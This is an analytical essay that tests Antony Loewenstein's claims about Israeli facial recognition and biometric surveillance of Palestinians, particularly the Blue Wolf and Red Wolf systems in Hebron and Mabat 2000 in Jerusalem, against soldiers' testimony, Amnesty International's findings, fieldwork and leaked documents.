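# Antony Loewenstein on facial recognition and biometric surveillance of Palestinians

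## Who Antony Loewenstein is and what he claims

Antony Loewenstein, born in Melbourne in 1974, is an Australian-German journalist, author and film-maker. He argues that Israel develops tools of control on Palestinians living under its military occupation and then sells those tools to other states. He makes this case in his book *The Palestine Laboratory*, published in May 2023. One of the tools he means is facial recognition software, which turns an image of a face into a set of numbers and compares it with stored sets to identify someone or confirm their identity.

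The Israeli army uses such software on Palestinians in the West Bank, especially in the city of Hebron. Soldiers there use a smartphone app, Blue Wolf, to photograph people and look them up. Residents have also described a checkpoint system, Red Wolf, the subject of Amnesty International UK's *Inside the Israeli authorities' surveillance machine*. Both systems reportedly draw on an army database called Wolf Pack.

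### Career and methods

Loewenstein has written about Israel and Palestine for some twenty years. His first book, *My Israel Question*, came out in 2006, and he lived in East Jerusalem from 2016 to 2020. According to the *Bio* on his website, his books in between dealt with subjects he later returned to. *The Blogging Revolution* (2008) was about the internet under repressive governments, and *Profits of Doom* (2013) and *Disaster Capitalism* (2015) were about companies that make money from war, catastrophe and privatisation. An essay he wrote for The New York Review of Books in 2019 partly inspired *The Palestine Laboratory*, which won the Walkley Book Award, a leading Australian journalism prize, in November 2023. According to the Sydney Writers' Festival's profile *Antony Loewenstein*, the book now exists in 17 editions and 12 languages.

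He has since made the argument in a podcast and a film. He hosted Drop Site News' *The Palestine Laboratory Podcast* (2024), which began that October. Al Jazeera English broadcast the two-part film, directed by Dan Davies, on 30 January and 6 February 2025. According to Al Jazeera's *‘The Palestine Laboratory’ exposes Israel’s export of unique systems of control* (2025), the first part focuses on Israel and Palestine during the Gaza war. The second follows Israeli technology to Greece, the US-Mexico border, Mexico and India, and also covers Israel's past arms trade with apartheid South Africa. Loewenstein is now writing another investigative book on Israel and Palestine, due in late 2027.

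Loewenstein gives his upbringing as one reason for the book. In an interview with his publisher, *Q&A with Antony Loewenstein, author of The Palestine Laboratory* (2023), he recalled a secular Jewish home "where supporting Israel was simply expected" and said that Israeli actions in the West Bank and Gaza had turned him against that belief. He told Paul of the Bangladeshi newspaper The Daily Star, in *‘Israel's main mission is not combating terrorism, but destroying Gaza’*, that most of his family died in the Holocaust. The idea of a safe haven therefore made sense to him as a child, and he learned only later about the Palestinians living under occupation.

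In the interview with his publisher, Loewenstein also says he relies on repeated visits, on what he saw while living in East Jerusalem, and on interviews with Israelis and Palestinians. He draws on Hebrew-language reporting that few people outside Israel read. He has gathered declassified files, talked to people whose phones Israeli spyware had infected, and obtained what he calls secret marketing brochures from Israeli companies.

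Not all of these sources bear on facial recognition. The declassified files he mentions concern Israel's dealings with South Africa under apartheid, Chile under Pinochet, and Myanmar. They are decent evidence of whom Israel has been willing to arm, but no evidence about surveillance cameras in Hebron. Brochures could be more relevant, since a company that wanted to advertise its record on Palestinians would presumably do so there. Loewenstein relies on other people's work for what soldiers do with the Blue Wolf app. When the American journalist Chris Hedges asked him about it on The Real News, some weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, he pointed to testimony that soldiers had given, usually anonymously.

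### The setting and the technology

Israel captured the West Bank, including East Jerusalem, from Jordan in the 1967 war. It annexed East Jerusalem, but most states reject the annexation. The rest of the West Bank remains under military occupation, although the Palestinian Authority runs civil affairs in the main towns. Loewenstein puts the number of Israeli settlers in the two areas at roughly 750,000. Settlers are Israeli citizens and can travel into Israel freely. A Palestinian from the West Bank who wants to enter Israel or East Jerusalem, whether for a job or a hospital appointment, generally needs a permit from the Israeli military authorities, who can refuse or revoke it. Soldiers, police or private guards inspect these permits at checkpoints. A biometric check, which measures a physical feature such as a fingerprint or face, links the permit to the person carrying it.

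Many checkpoints are well inside the West Bank and have nothing to do with entering Israel. Hebron is the extreme case, because settlers live in the middle of a large Palestinian city. A 1997 agreement gave the Palestinian Authority control of the larger part, H1, and left Israel in direct control of H2, which includes most of the Old City and is home to some 33,000 Palestinians and several hundred settlers. A guest on WNYC's *Israeli Military Surveillance Program Targets And Monitors Palestinians Using Facial Recognition Technology* stressed how strange it is to an outsider that the checkpoints control people's movements within a city. Somebody in H2 may have to pass through one to visit a relative or get to school, perhaps several times a day, so a system that logged each crossing would build up a fair record of that person's life.

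Facial recognition software finds the face in an image and aligns it so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions. A neural network, trained on a very large number of photographs, then converts the face into a template, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. Training pushes templates of the same person close together and templates of different people apart, so the distance between two templates measures how alike the faces are. To confirm an identity, the software compares the new template with one stored template, such as the one linked to a permit. To find an unknown identity, it compares the new template with everything in the database and returns the nearest one if the likeness passes the operator's threshold. A looser threshold misses fewer people but produces more false matches. A larger database also produces more false matches. If one comparison in 100,000 gives a false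 match, a search through 3.5 million photographs would produce about 35 wrong candidates on average. The error rate is only an illustration, but 3.5 million is the number of Palestinians' photographs in the headline of The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. The software can recognise only people whose faces are already on file, so an army that wants to use it has to collect photographs first. A match only opens a file. In Blue Wolf, according to the account on WNYC, the file comes up red, yellow or green, and the colour indicates whether the soldier should arrest the person, detain them or let them pass.

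### Three claims

Loewenstein tends to present his argument as a single story, in which Israel watches Palestinians, learns from watching them and sells the result. These are three claims, and each needs different evidence.

One of Loewenstein's claims is that automated surveillance governs how Palestinians move from day to day. In a passage of his book that Hedges read out on The Real News, he writes that many checkpoints "use facial recognition technology and biometric details to document their every move." He went further in conversation, telling Hedges that the information the army gathers affects Palestinians' "freedom of movement from place to place" within the West Bank, and potentially their travel to Israel or overseas. He added that they cannot find out what their files contain. He was more careful about discrimination, which he said the database "potentially" serves. Proof that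 the army logs movements would not show that the database affects them, because soldiers might still decide who passes much as they did before there were cameras. Supporting his claim would require evidence that soldiers turn people back because of what is in their files.

He also claims that the occupation serves as a testing ground, which is the core of his laboratory argument. In the interview with his publisher, Loewenstein called the West Bank and Gaza "the perfect place to develop and test new weapons systems", including surveillance drones and intelligence-gathering tools. In an interview that the columnist Alex Lo published as *How Israel’s technology of occupation spreads around the world*, he explained the word "laboratory" by describing Palestinians as "guinea pigs" for equipment that included spyware, smart walls, drones and biometric tools, as well as facial recognition.

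Loewenstein uses "test" in two senses. An engineer tests a product to find faults and then changes it, while a salesman calls a product tested once an army has used it in earnest. Any equipment in daily service meets the second sense, which is the one Loewenstein had in mind when he told Paul that Israel uses the occupied territories to "prove to other countries how effective they are" at suppressing dissent. To show that the army experiments on Palestinians in the first sense, one would want to know how the software changed because of its use in Hebron.

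Loewenstein also wrote, in *The Technology of Occupation Has Become One of Israel's Main Exports*, that the tools Israel uses to repress Palestinians "are sold to over 130 nations around the world". He named facial recognition among the technologies that sellers market as "battle-tested", a trade term for equipment already used in real operations. In the interview with his publisher, he said that the companies behind the facial recognition at the checkpoints sell it to "countless other institutions and countries".

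The figure of 130 cannot support that last statement. Loewenstein told Hedges that it covers states that have bought "some form of Israeli defense technology", so it includes a government that bought only missiles. Supporting a claim about facial recognition requires identifying a particular product, its seller and its buyer.

He also thinks Israel's example encourages nationalist governments elsewhere, which see a state dominate an unwanted population for decades with few consequences. On The Real News he described this as Israel "selling the idea of getting away with it". He may well be right, but a record of arms sales could not confirm or refute this claim. He does not blame Israel for all repression. In the same conversation he said that American police need no Israeli training to mistreat minorities, and that the United States sells far more weapons than Israel does.

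Two reviewers who largely admire the book question what makes Israel distinctive. Zonszein (2023), in *Why Israel tests its spyware on Palestinians*, observed that a foreign policy Loewenstein calls "amoral and opportunistic" hardly sets Israel apart from other states. Meghar (2025), in *Book Review — The Palestine Laboratory*, argues from Marxist theory that arms industries everywhere seek profit from conflict, so an account of Israel's arms industry needs a theory of the wider economic system. Loewenstein addresses the question in a quotation on the page for Films For Action's *The Palestine Laboratory* (2025). He says that many states sell arms, but only Israel's industry combines them with surveillance and "architectural techniques" in one system for controlling a population, built on years of practice in Palestine.

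Any one of the three claims could be false without making the others false. For example, an army could track people at checkpoints with software it never sells, and a company could sell many cameras abroad that no soldier has used in Hebron.

### Facial recognition in the book

Loewenstein gives facial recognition no chapter of its own in *The Palestine Laboratory*, which makes sense if the tools form one system. The book's seven chapters run from "Selling Weapons to Anybody Who Wants Them" to "Social Media Companies Don't Like Palestinians". The sixth, "Israeli Mass Surveillance in the Brain of Your Phone", is largely about spyware such as Pegasus, which lets a government read everything on a target's phone. The Walkley judges, whom Remmerswaal (2023) quoted in *Antony Loewenstein Has Won the 2023 Walkley Book Award*, praised the book for exposing technology "from hacking software to drones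 and even 3G mapping", a list that does not include facial recognition.

Facial recognition comes up in passing in several places in Loewenstein's book *The Palestine Laboratory*. Leiden University's *Book Review* points to page 91, where he describes a steep rise in face and other biometric scans in the occupied territories since at least 2005. Antichi's (2024) review mentions Blue Wolf between the surveillance that Israel introduced during the Covid-19 pandemic and a remote-controlled weapon that fires tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. Meghar notes that the chapter on phones also covers real-time facial recognition in public spaces, which Israeli companies offered to other countries during the pandemic. Readers will need other sources to learn how the army's systems work or how often they stop the wrong person.

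Loewenstein's sentence about checkpoints that document every move comes from a discussion of privatisation, in which he argues that private companies now run much of the occupation. Zonszein, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, was persuaded by his case that Israel profits from surveillance, and gave Blue Wolf as her first example. She was less convinced by what he says in the privatisation discussion about the people under surveillance. He writes that many Palestinians are unaware of the privatisation because harassment is the same whether a soldier or a contractor does it. Zonszein pointed out that he supports this generalisation with one Palestinian voice. This is a more serious fault here than it would be in a chapter on arms deals, where the best sources are officials and documents, because the people who know most about daily movement are those who queue at the checkpoint.

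## What soldiers, investigators and documents show about the systems

### Soldiers' testimony on Blue Wolf

Much of what outsiders know about Blue Wolf comes from soldiers. Several who used the app spoke to Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli army veterans that collects and corroborates testimony about service in the occupied territories. A Washington Post article by Elizabeth Dwoskin brought the programme to wide attention in November 2021 and also described the Wolf Pack database.

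Before the Blue Wolf app, soldiers looked people up by telephone. According to *Algorithmic State Violence* (Goodfriend, 2023), a soldier who stopped someone called an operations room, which passed the details to the brigade, and the brigade checked them with the District Coordination Office. This took twenty to thirty minutes, while the person waited under guard. With Blue Wolf, the soldier scans an identity card or photographs a face, and the phone shows a colour and the person's address, employment record and permits.

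Accounts of the colours differ slightly. Goodfriend writes that red means detain and yellow means delay, whereas the account on WNYC said red means arrest and yellow means detain. A first sergeant quoted in Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) remembered options to detain, arrest, release or leave alone. None of the soldiers Goodfriend quotes explains why someone would be marked yellow.

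Looking someone up by identity card doesn't require facial recognition. The soldiers describe in most detail how they filled the database with faces. One said that patrols had orders to collect ten faces. The soldier stopped a passer-by, entered the person's identity number, and photographed the card and then the face, which gave the army a picture with a name attached. "We don't need suspicious signs in order to take photos," said a veteran who served in Hebron in 2020, whose officers might ask for twenty matches before a guard shift. One soldier said troops asked permission first. Another recalled people saying they were unwilling and an assertive squad commander photographing them anyway.

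Two soldiers who served in Hebron in 2020 said that the app ranked units by how many faces they had photographed and that commanders rewarded the winners. One prize was a film night off base. The highest score seems to have been above 1,000 faces a week, and some soldiers recalled a target of 1,500. In March 2022, four months after the Washington Post's article, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported a quota of fifty per shift. At 1,500 a week, soldiers would in 22 weeks take as many photographs as H2 has Palestinian residents, so either they were photographing the same people repeatedly or many of their subjects came from elsewhere. A contest over quantity also gives soldiers little reason to care whether the picture is good or the identity number is right.

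Soldiers also took photographs in homes. The army had long sent troops into the houses of Palestinians it did not suspect of any offence to record the layout and the occupants, a practice it calls mapping. During one such visit in Hebron in September 2021, the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem filmed soldiers lining up a family, including children, and photographing them.

Wolf Pack is the database behind the app. A staff member of Breaking the Silence, himself a former soldier, told Amnesty International that it contains people's names, homes, relatives and photographs, along with anything else the military's Civil Administration collects. The Washington Post reported that it includes permits, number plates and whether the person is wanted. The Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, shares and controls the information and helps decide whom to arrest. The database's stated purpose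 is to hold a profile of every Palestinian in the West Bank, though the army may not have achieved this.

This evidence comes from a small number of people. The army has not officially confirmed that Blue Wolf uses facial recognition, and Amnesty International's case that it does relies on four testimonies, press reports and an instructional video in which the army acknowledges the app. Breaking the Silence opposes the occupation, so some care is needed, but the accounts agree with one another and the video makes them hard to dismiss. Soldiers are good witnesses to their orders and to what appeared on their screens, but they would not normally know how the matching works or how often it fails.

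### Red Wolf in Hebron

Amnesty International began its investigation in late 2021 and interviewed 21 people in person in May and June 2022. Seven lived in Hebron and fourteen in East Jerusalem. The researchers surveyed cameras systematically in East Jerusalem but judged this too dangerous in Hebron, where they relied on observation and some photographs. They decided from the start not to engage with Israeli officials because of the risk of leaks and the risk to staff. Amnesty did not write to the Israeli state until 19 April 2023 and had received no reply when it published two weeks later.

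The investigators saw the outside of Checkpoint 56, on Shuhada Street, with its two turnstiles and at least 24 cameras and other sensors. They relied on a commander stationed in Hebron, who had spoken to Breaking the Silence, for an account of what happens inside. Two other members of the military independently backed up the commander's account.

According to the commander, a person entering the checkpoint faces about ten cameras. The system photographs the face, compares it with those on file and shows the result on the soldier's computer. It recognizes someone who passes through regularly at once, so that "he's already lit green for me even before he showed me an ID". If the system does not yet recognize a face, the soldier can attach an identity number to the photograph then or later. Here too there was a competition to enter the most new names. The commander mentions only green. Yellow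 and red appear in accounts of Blue Wolf, and it is unclear whether the checkpoint system uses them.

Two residents of H2 who had gone through the turnstile gave accounts that fit the commander's well. Safaa, a single mother in the Tel Rumeida neighbourhood, said that soldiers told her who she was without seeing any papers. Hamad said he had recently passed without showing his. (Amnesty International gave its Palestinian interviewees pseudonyms.) Together, these accounts are good evidence that facial recognition was working at the checkpoint.

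The organisation goes further than this in three places, writing that soldiers train and optimise the recognition algorithm. But the commander's words about teaching the system also fit a simpler process, in which the soldier labels a stored template with a name and the neural network that produces the templates does not change. Labelling makes the database more useful in Hebron, but only a change to the network would improve the software itself. The testimony does not show which of these took place.

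The link between Red Wolf and the other Wolf systems is also an inference, and nobody quoted on the point had seen it. Amnesty International concludes that there is a "high likelihood" of a connection because Red Wolf seems to call up the same sort of information as Blue Wolf and Wolf Pack. That seems reasonable, since an army with one large file on each resident would be unlikely to build a second for the turnstiles.

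The third inference matters most for Loewenstein's claim about movement, because it concerns refusals. The full investigation says the system "may" deny entry to someone it does not recognise. Amnesty International's press release, *Israel using previously-unreported facial recognition system to 'automate apartheid' against Palestinians*, makes the stronger claim that such a person "will be denied passage". The commander's account suggests that at least some unrecognised people are not refused, because a soldier can match an unknown face to an identity card. Five people told the researchers they suspected that facial recognition governed who got through. Eyad, who lives near the Ibrahimi Mosque, said soldiers can tell a man on his way home that his name is not in the database and turn him back. That is serious, but a soldier could say the same using a printed list of residents, and such a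 list existed in effect from 2015, when the army closed most of H2 to Palestinians not registered as living there.

Facial recognition in Hebron also predates the name Red Wolf. The UN's humanitarian office counted 21 permanently staffed checkpoints in H2 in 2019 and reported that six had turnstiles, metal detectors and facial recognition. Residents and aid workers said that in the same year the military summoned people to Checkpoint 56 and photographed them several times each, and that those who refused lost access to their homes. Witnesses described Red Wolf to Amnesty International in 2022 as a new system, yet a footnote dates the commander's testimony to 2020. Red Wolf may have been an upgrade, or outsiders may have learned the name late.

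The best evidence that a scan can change what happens to somebody concerns the phone app. In June 2022 an activist with Youth Against Settlements, a Palestinian group in Hebron, was leading a tour when a soldier approached and talked to the visitors. The soldier scanned the face of the activist, whom the soldier then detained, handcuffed, took into an abandoned house and threatened to kill. The group also said that about ten of its members could not enter the area and that soldiers threw them out on recognising them. Both accounts come from one organisation, whose members the army already had reasons to notice, but they show the file having the effect Loewenstein describes.

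The older restrictions probably affect most residents more than surveillance does. The closure of part of Shuhada Street requires no cameras, yet it turns a walk of 100 or 200 metres into one of about three kilometres, according to the UN office. Ahmed, who has lived in H2 all his life, showed the researchers the spot near his house beyond which he could not go. He attributed this to his identity card, although he thought surveillance had made people more afraid of the area.

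The evidence of discrimination is stronger than Loewenstein's word "potentially" suggests. Palestinians are the only residents of H2 who have to use these checkpoints, while settlers take other roads. The databases also hold only Palestinians' data. This inequality would remain even if the software were perfectly accurate.

### Mabat 2000 in Jerusalem's Old City

The police run the cameras in East Jerusalem. They set up the Mabat 2000 system shortly before the year 2000 to cover as many of the Old City's streets and alleys as possible, and officers watch the video feeds around the clock from a control centre. Amnesty International draws much of its history of the system from Who Profits, a research centre that tracks companies involved in the occupation. According to Who Profits, the authorities planned in 2017 to add facial recognition and watch lists, which send an alert when a chosen person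 comes into view. The government then set aside 400 million shekels, about $114 million, to expand the network.

Camera counts vary by source and by what they include. Who Profits gives 400 in the Old City. The Jerusalem municipality confirmed 1,000 in 2020, and the figure in the press release is "thousands". The municipality's more informative figure is that 100 of its cameras fed servers that could analyse the data. An officer may recognise someone on a camera without such a link, but the camera cannot identify anyone automatically. The municipality described the analysis as a way to spot unusual activity, which is a different task from identifying people by their faces.

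Amnesty International researchers walked from Sheikh Jarrah to Damascus Gate and through the Old City with a 360-degree camera and estimated that there were one or two surveillance cameras for every five metres. In Wadi Hilweh, part of the Silwan neighbourhood just south of the walls, Ariel Caine of Tampere University estimates that the number of cameras rose from 60 in 2008 to 243 in December 2022. Jawad Siyam, who directs an information centre there, put the number at over 500. Caine's figure is the safer one to use because it comes from repeated surveys on foot. Some of these cameras belong to settlers, though Siyam says the police can use the footage.

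The researchers identified the cameras' makers by comparing what they saw with catalogue pictures. They found dozens of cameras from the Chinese company Hikvision in the Old City, and others from TKH Security, a Dutch firm. Hikvision advertises facial recognition for several of the models, which shows what the cameras could do, but Amnesty International only suspects a connection to Mabat 2000 and cannot say who supplies the recognition software. TKH replied that it had done no business with its former Israeli distributor "in the past few years". Hikvision did not answer the questions. Both companies were selling into Israel, which is relevant to the argument about exports.

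Some evidence suggests the systems are used on the street. Volunteers verified 39 videos from East Jerusalem, and 15 of them showed detentions in which the security forces appeared to use technology to register, identify or record people. In one, an officer with a tablet asks a Palestinian man to take off his cap. Siyam said that police sometimes make no arrests at a protest and come back days later, often at night, for people whose faces they have identified. The police may well use Mabat 2000 to identify them, but officers could also do it by looking through the footage themselves.

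### Fieldwork inside the houses

Sophia Goodfriend, an anthropologist then at Duke University, did 24 months of research in Israel and the West Bank for a dissertation on AI and military rule. She conducted her Hebron interviews in the winter of 2021 to 2022. She focused less on checkpoints than on what the systems require of the people who live around them, which soldiers' accounts and camera counts would not reveal.

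Samira (a pseudonym), a mother of six, has had army cameras on her roof since early 2021. Soldiers come without warning to restart them after power cuts and repair them after bad weather, and the only way up is through her front door and living room. Once, when nobody was home, they broke the door off its hinge. She told Goodfriend that soldiers entered occasionally before the cameras were installed, but now she keeps her headscarf on indoors and hesitates to go out in case they come. A few hundred metres away, soldiers cut down an oak that had screened another woman's patio and put up a pole with a camera pointing at her front door. Her son hung a tarpaulin in front of the camera, but the army took it down the next day.

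The army promotes such technology as a way to reduce friction with Palestinians. Samira's case is good evidence against that claim, because soldiers come to her home because of the equipment. It is weaker evidence about Blue Wolf. Goodfriend treats the rooftop cameras as part of the same programme, but Blue Wolf is a phone app, and a householder cannot know what a camera on the roof is connected to. Goodfriend also reports, as rumours, residents' claims that the army could see through walls. These are evidence of fear rather than of the army's capability.

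She also records what sounds like a specific mistake. Issa Amro, a co-founder of Youth Against Settlements, said that Blue Wolf had flagged a thirteen-year-old girl as a security threat while she was on her way home from school and that soldiers held her for five hours. Amro told the story second-hand, and it is unclear from his account whether the software misidentified her or correctly matched her to a file with a bad rating. Better cameras might fix a misidentification, but they would not fix a bad rating.

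The sources overlap more than the number of publications suggests. Amro had worked with Breaking the Silence and the Washington Post before introducing Goodfriend to Samira, and members of the group Amro co-founded gave Amnesty International some of its strongest material. Both investigations cite the same soldier's testimony about taking photos without suspicion. Agreement among three publications should therefore not count as three independent confirmations, though the overlap does not make any of the material untrue.

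### The Amazon documents

Leaked army documents provide an independent check on these accounts, though they mainly concern Gaza. On 16 November 2026, Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham reported in the Guardian that the army had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv in order to use Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image analysis service. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, an army department called Rolling Stone told Amazon about the upload in early 2024, during the first months of the war in Gaza.

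Rolling Stone keeps photographs of people from the West Bank as well as Gaza. According to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*, the system's records include millions of identity-card photos. If so, the photographs soldiers took to meet their quotas would seem to supplement a much larger official collection. But it is uncertain where all of the uploaded images came from, and The Jerusalem Post's account mentions neither Wolf Pack nor Blue Wolf by name. The 3.5 million photographs may also show fewer than 3.5 million people, since the army may hold several of one person.

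Accounts of what happened next are hard to reconcile. The Jerusalem Post reports that the army used Rekognition early in the war to look for hostages and people it suspected of terrorism. BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, a short item based on Haaretz's coverage, reports that it is unclear whether the system ever became operational. Perhaps the army ran trials but never put the system into regular use. The documents do not show that a Rekognition match decided any arrest. They also do not show what similarity threshold the army set or whether a person reviewed the results.

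The army declined to discuss its operational contracts with The Jerusalem Post. Amazon's cloud division told the Guardian that it has no "visibility" into what customers run on its servers, and denied that soldiers had worked from its Tel Aviv offices. Neither the army nor Amazon disputed the upload in these replies.

### Accuracy, scale and present use

It is unknown how often Blue Wolf or Red Wolf misidentifies people. The available accuracy figures are for other products and come from people with an interest in them. In 2015 a senior Jerusalem police officer claimed a 95% identification rate for Mabat 2000, two years before its planned facial recognition upgrade, and Hikvision advertises 90% accuracy for its technology. Neither figure gives the rate of false matches, which is the one that matters to an innocent person at a turnstile. The New York Times reported that commercial facial recognition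 used by the army in Gaza had wrongly flagged civilians as militants. But the army was using drone footage and pictures of crowds there, whereas a turnstile holds people still in front of a camera.

The number of people in Wolf Pack is also unknown, as are the rules, if any, for deleting a file. An activist in Hebron told Amnesty International in February 2023 that residents could not find out what soldiers had access to or go to court to change how they used it.

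Blue Wolf still appears to be in use. Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Israel Uploaded 3.5M Photos of Palestinians to Amazon Facial Recognition Tech*, uses the present tense to describe soldiers scanning faces with it, and according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the Guardian's findings, soldiers in the West Bank collect images with specialised phone apps. Neither article adds a new firsthand account of the app; the existing ones are from 2020 to early 2023.

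The Blue Wolf app had spread beyond Hebron by 2021. Soldiers at the Gush Etzion junction, on the road to Jerusalem, pointed their weapons at Palestinians and threatened them because the soldiers had no Blue Wolf phone to identify them with, according to testimony from that year. Troops also reportedly photographed villagers around Hebron and got children out of bed near Nablus, in the northern West Bank, to take their pictures. It is harder to say whether Red Wolf has spread too, because Amnesty International looked for it only in Hebron.

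## Loewenstein's own reporting on life under surveillance

### From the book to the film

Loewenstein has become more definite about the Wolf systems since he first wrote about them. His book covers Blue Wolf, which Zonszein, reviewing the book, describes as a way of scanning faces at Hebron's checkpoints and storing the images without consent. Red Wolf came too late for the book, because Amnesty International made it public only on 2 May 2023, the month the book appeared.

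In two interviews late that year he was fairly careful. He told The Real News that the "aim" of Blue Wolf was to gather data on every Palestinian man, woman and child, and he told WIRED there were "indications" that the data affected work permits, movement and travel abroad. By November 2025 he was describing the aim as a fact. In another interview with Hedges, also titled *The Palestine Laboratory*, he said the database was "monitoring and documenting every single Palestinian". He said soldiers record what people do and say, where they go and work, and what they look like. He also described both Blue Wolf and Red Wolf as something soldiers have on their phones, although Red Wolf is the one at the turnstiles. He treats the AI targeting in Gaza as a separate system.

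Issa Amro of Youth Against Settlements appears in the film's Hebron scenes. Hedges remembered cameras on rooftops, sensors in the ground and a weapon he could not identify. Loewenstein said there were dozens, if not hundreds, of cameras, and that the army and the settlers each run their own. He described sealed front doors, and said Palestinians may not walk on some of the streets where they live, even though a settler who arrived from New York last week may.

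Loewenstein is right that there are two sets of cameras, the army's and the settlers'. Amnesty International also found settlers expanding their own surveillance, at times with hardware similar to the army's. But the two systems may be less separate than he suggests. According to Global Voices' *Israel is using surveillance technology to subjugate and target Palestinians* (2024), an app called White Wolf lets settlers search the database of Palestinians.

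Amro is well placed to describe all this, but he was not a new witness. Amnesty International's *Surveillance stifles activism* names him as the activist whom a soldier detained during a tour in June 2022, and reports that soldiers raided his organisation's offices that October. So the film's main witness in Hebron is also at the centre of the best documented case of a scan changing how a soldier behaved. The film lets viewers judge him for themselves, but his appearance does not add a second case.

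### Which statements hold up

Good evidence supports the core of Loewenstein's account, that soldiers photograph Palestinians whom they do not suspect of anything and treat people differently according to what the phone shows. He overstates his case when he says the army does this "without the knowledge" of Palestinians. People know when a soldier stops and photographs them. Applicants for permits to enter Israel also know, since they must first go to a military office to be photographed and fingerprinted, according to WLRN's *Face Recognition Lets Palestinians Cross Israeli Checkposts Fast, But Raises Concerns*, an NPR story from 2019. But people may well not know when they are scanned at a turnstile.

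His claim about permits and foreign travel is plausible but undocumented. He gives the example of a Palestinian who wants to study abroad but whom Israel refuses on security grounds because of "some random piece of information". But Israel had been restricting Palestinians' movement through closures for some twenty-five years before Blue Wolf existed. None of the soldiers' testimony ties such a refusal to the app, so the evidence still amounts to "indications", as it did in 2023.

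He also told The Real News that every soldier in the occupied territories has the system. Amro said much the same to Amnesty International. But some soldiers at the Gush Etzion junction had no Blue Wolf phone in 2021, though the app may have spread since.

The claim that the army has recorded every Palestinian depends on what counts as a record. In 2019 Israeli defence officials told NPR that the biometric database held about 450,000 of the West Bank's 2.7 million Palestinians, or one in six. That was before Blue Wolf, and the number must have grown considerably since. The Jerusalem Post reported 3.5 million uploaded photographs, but that figure doesn't show how many people were recorded. Soldiers attached new faces to existing identity numbers, so the army presumably already had most adults' names but not their faces. Mona Shtaya, a Palestinian digital rights advocate who appears in the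 film, had made a more cautious claim than Loewenstein's. Shtaya (2022) wrote in *Nowhere to hide* that Wolf Pack "seeks to profile" every Palestinian in the West Bank.

Loewenstein says that what people say goes into the database. Israel does collect speech, but probably not in these systems. Goodfriend and Shtaya do not list speech among the contents of a person's file, although Shtaya's list includes family history and education. Intelligence sources quoted by Responsible Statecraft said the army had turned to technology companies' cloud services because it needed room for billions of audio files, and the Guardian reported that one system had gathered nearly all Palestinian phone calls. An intelligence officer could perhaps change someone's security rating because of a call, and the soldier at the checkpoint would then see the rating without hearing the call. This is a guess, and no soldier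 has described it.

The claim that cameras detect emotion has even weaker support. Hedges recalled a passage in the film about someone who quarrels with a brother, walks into the street looking angry and sets off the system. Loewenstein attributed the point to Shtaya and agreed that cameras can determine "people's supposed feelings", and so their freedom of movement. Shtaya's 2022 article discusses cameras at some length but does not mention any that detect anger.

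The idea has some basis. In October 2020 Amit Cohen, then the army's commander in the West Bank, boasted that Hebron had sensors that could "identify what is unusual and what is not", as Goodfriend reports. But software could flag a running figure or a gathering crowd without detecting anyone's mood. Global Voices lists sentiment analysis among the technologies covered by Project Nimbus, the contract that Google and Amazon signed with the Israeli government in 2021, but does not connect it to any camera in Hebron. The Israeli company Suspect Detection Systems has built a device that measures heat in the face and is meant to detect heightened emotion. WLRN reported its use in a Moscow railway station and at a border crossing in Asia, but not on Palestinians. So the technology exists, but there is no good evidence that the army uses it in the West Bank.

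Shtaya says Palestinians feel they must look calm in front of cameras, which would be true even if no camera could recognize faces. She and Loewenstein say people are just as cautious online. His Palestinian friends told him they censor themselves heavily out of fear, and he points to arrests of people who had only written something critical. This is plausible, and fear of arrest would be enough to explain the self-censorship without facial recognition. The research Shtaya cites studied Wikipedia users rather than Palestinians, and found that they searched less for terms such as "jihad" after Edward Snowden revealed US mass surveillance in 2013. Shtaya also blames the Palestinian Authority, which monitors its opponents to stop them speaking out. Loewenstein mentioned only Israel when he discussed this with Hedges.

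Loewenstein's most extreme figure is about the warnings on soldiers' phones. He told Hedges that when a soldier stops someone whose file describes them as a security threat, the description is "complete bollocks" in "99.9% of cases". Nobody outside the army knows how many people have such a warning or how many of them are dangerous, so the figure can only be rhetorical.

The idea behind the figure is more reasonable. If one person in 10,000 is planning an attack and the army flags 1,000 of them, including the attacker, then 999 of the 1,000 warnings (99.9%) are false, even though the system missed no attackers. Whenever attackers are rare and the criteria are broad, most warnings will be wrong. But this result depends on assumptions, and Loewenstein presents his figure as a fact about Hebron. A warning may also mean something other than a planned attack, such as that the police want to question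 someone.

By coincidence, AnyVision, the Israeli company whose software checks faces at the crossings into Israel, advertised a 99.9% identification rate. Both figures could be true, because software can recognise almost everyone correctly and still bring up a file containing a baseless warning.

### Hebron as a model for the West Bank

Loewenstein told Hedges that Hebron "is the laboratory" within the West Bank, where the army tests forms of control before using them elsewhere. He credited the idea partly to an Israeli film-maker's documentary. Ori Givati, a former soldier who served in Hebron and is now advocacy director of Breaking the Silence, told openDemocracy that "Hebron is the laboratory for technology but also the laboratory for violence."

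Blue Wolf fits this reasonably well, since soldiers were using it near Nablus and at Gush Etzion within about a year of its launch. Facial recognition as a whole fits less well, because at least some of the technology reached Hebron from elsewhere. The army began installing it at the crossings into Israel in late 2018, and Goodfriend writes that automatic identity checks were in use at major crossings before Blue Wolf brought them to the streets.

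### The Israeli case and the replies

Israeli officials say the technology makes the occupation less intrusive. Dany Tirza, a retired general who planned the route of the separation barrier in the West Bank, made the fullest case for this in a February 2022 interview with Goodfriend. During the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising of 2000 to 2005, the army treated single men aged 17 to 25 as possible terrorists, especially if they came from refugee camps. Soldiers strip-searched them at checkpoints and stopped them in the street, but Tirza said "people were slipping out from under our watch". Later, more attackers acted alone and did not match the profile. Tirza said biometrics were a way "to find the right people, and leave everyone else alone". He founded a company that sells body cameras with facial recognition, so he has an interest in making this argument.

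The argument is still serious, because if soldiers are going to stop people anyway, a check that takes seconds is better for the person stopped than half an hour under guard. But Blue Wolf also gave soldiers a new reason to stop people. They had a quota of faces to photograph, which is hard to reconcile with leaving everyone else alone. Amro told Goodfriend that collecting the photographs had increased friction, and that soldiers had held children for hours for allegedly refusing to pose.

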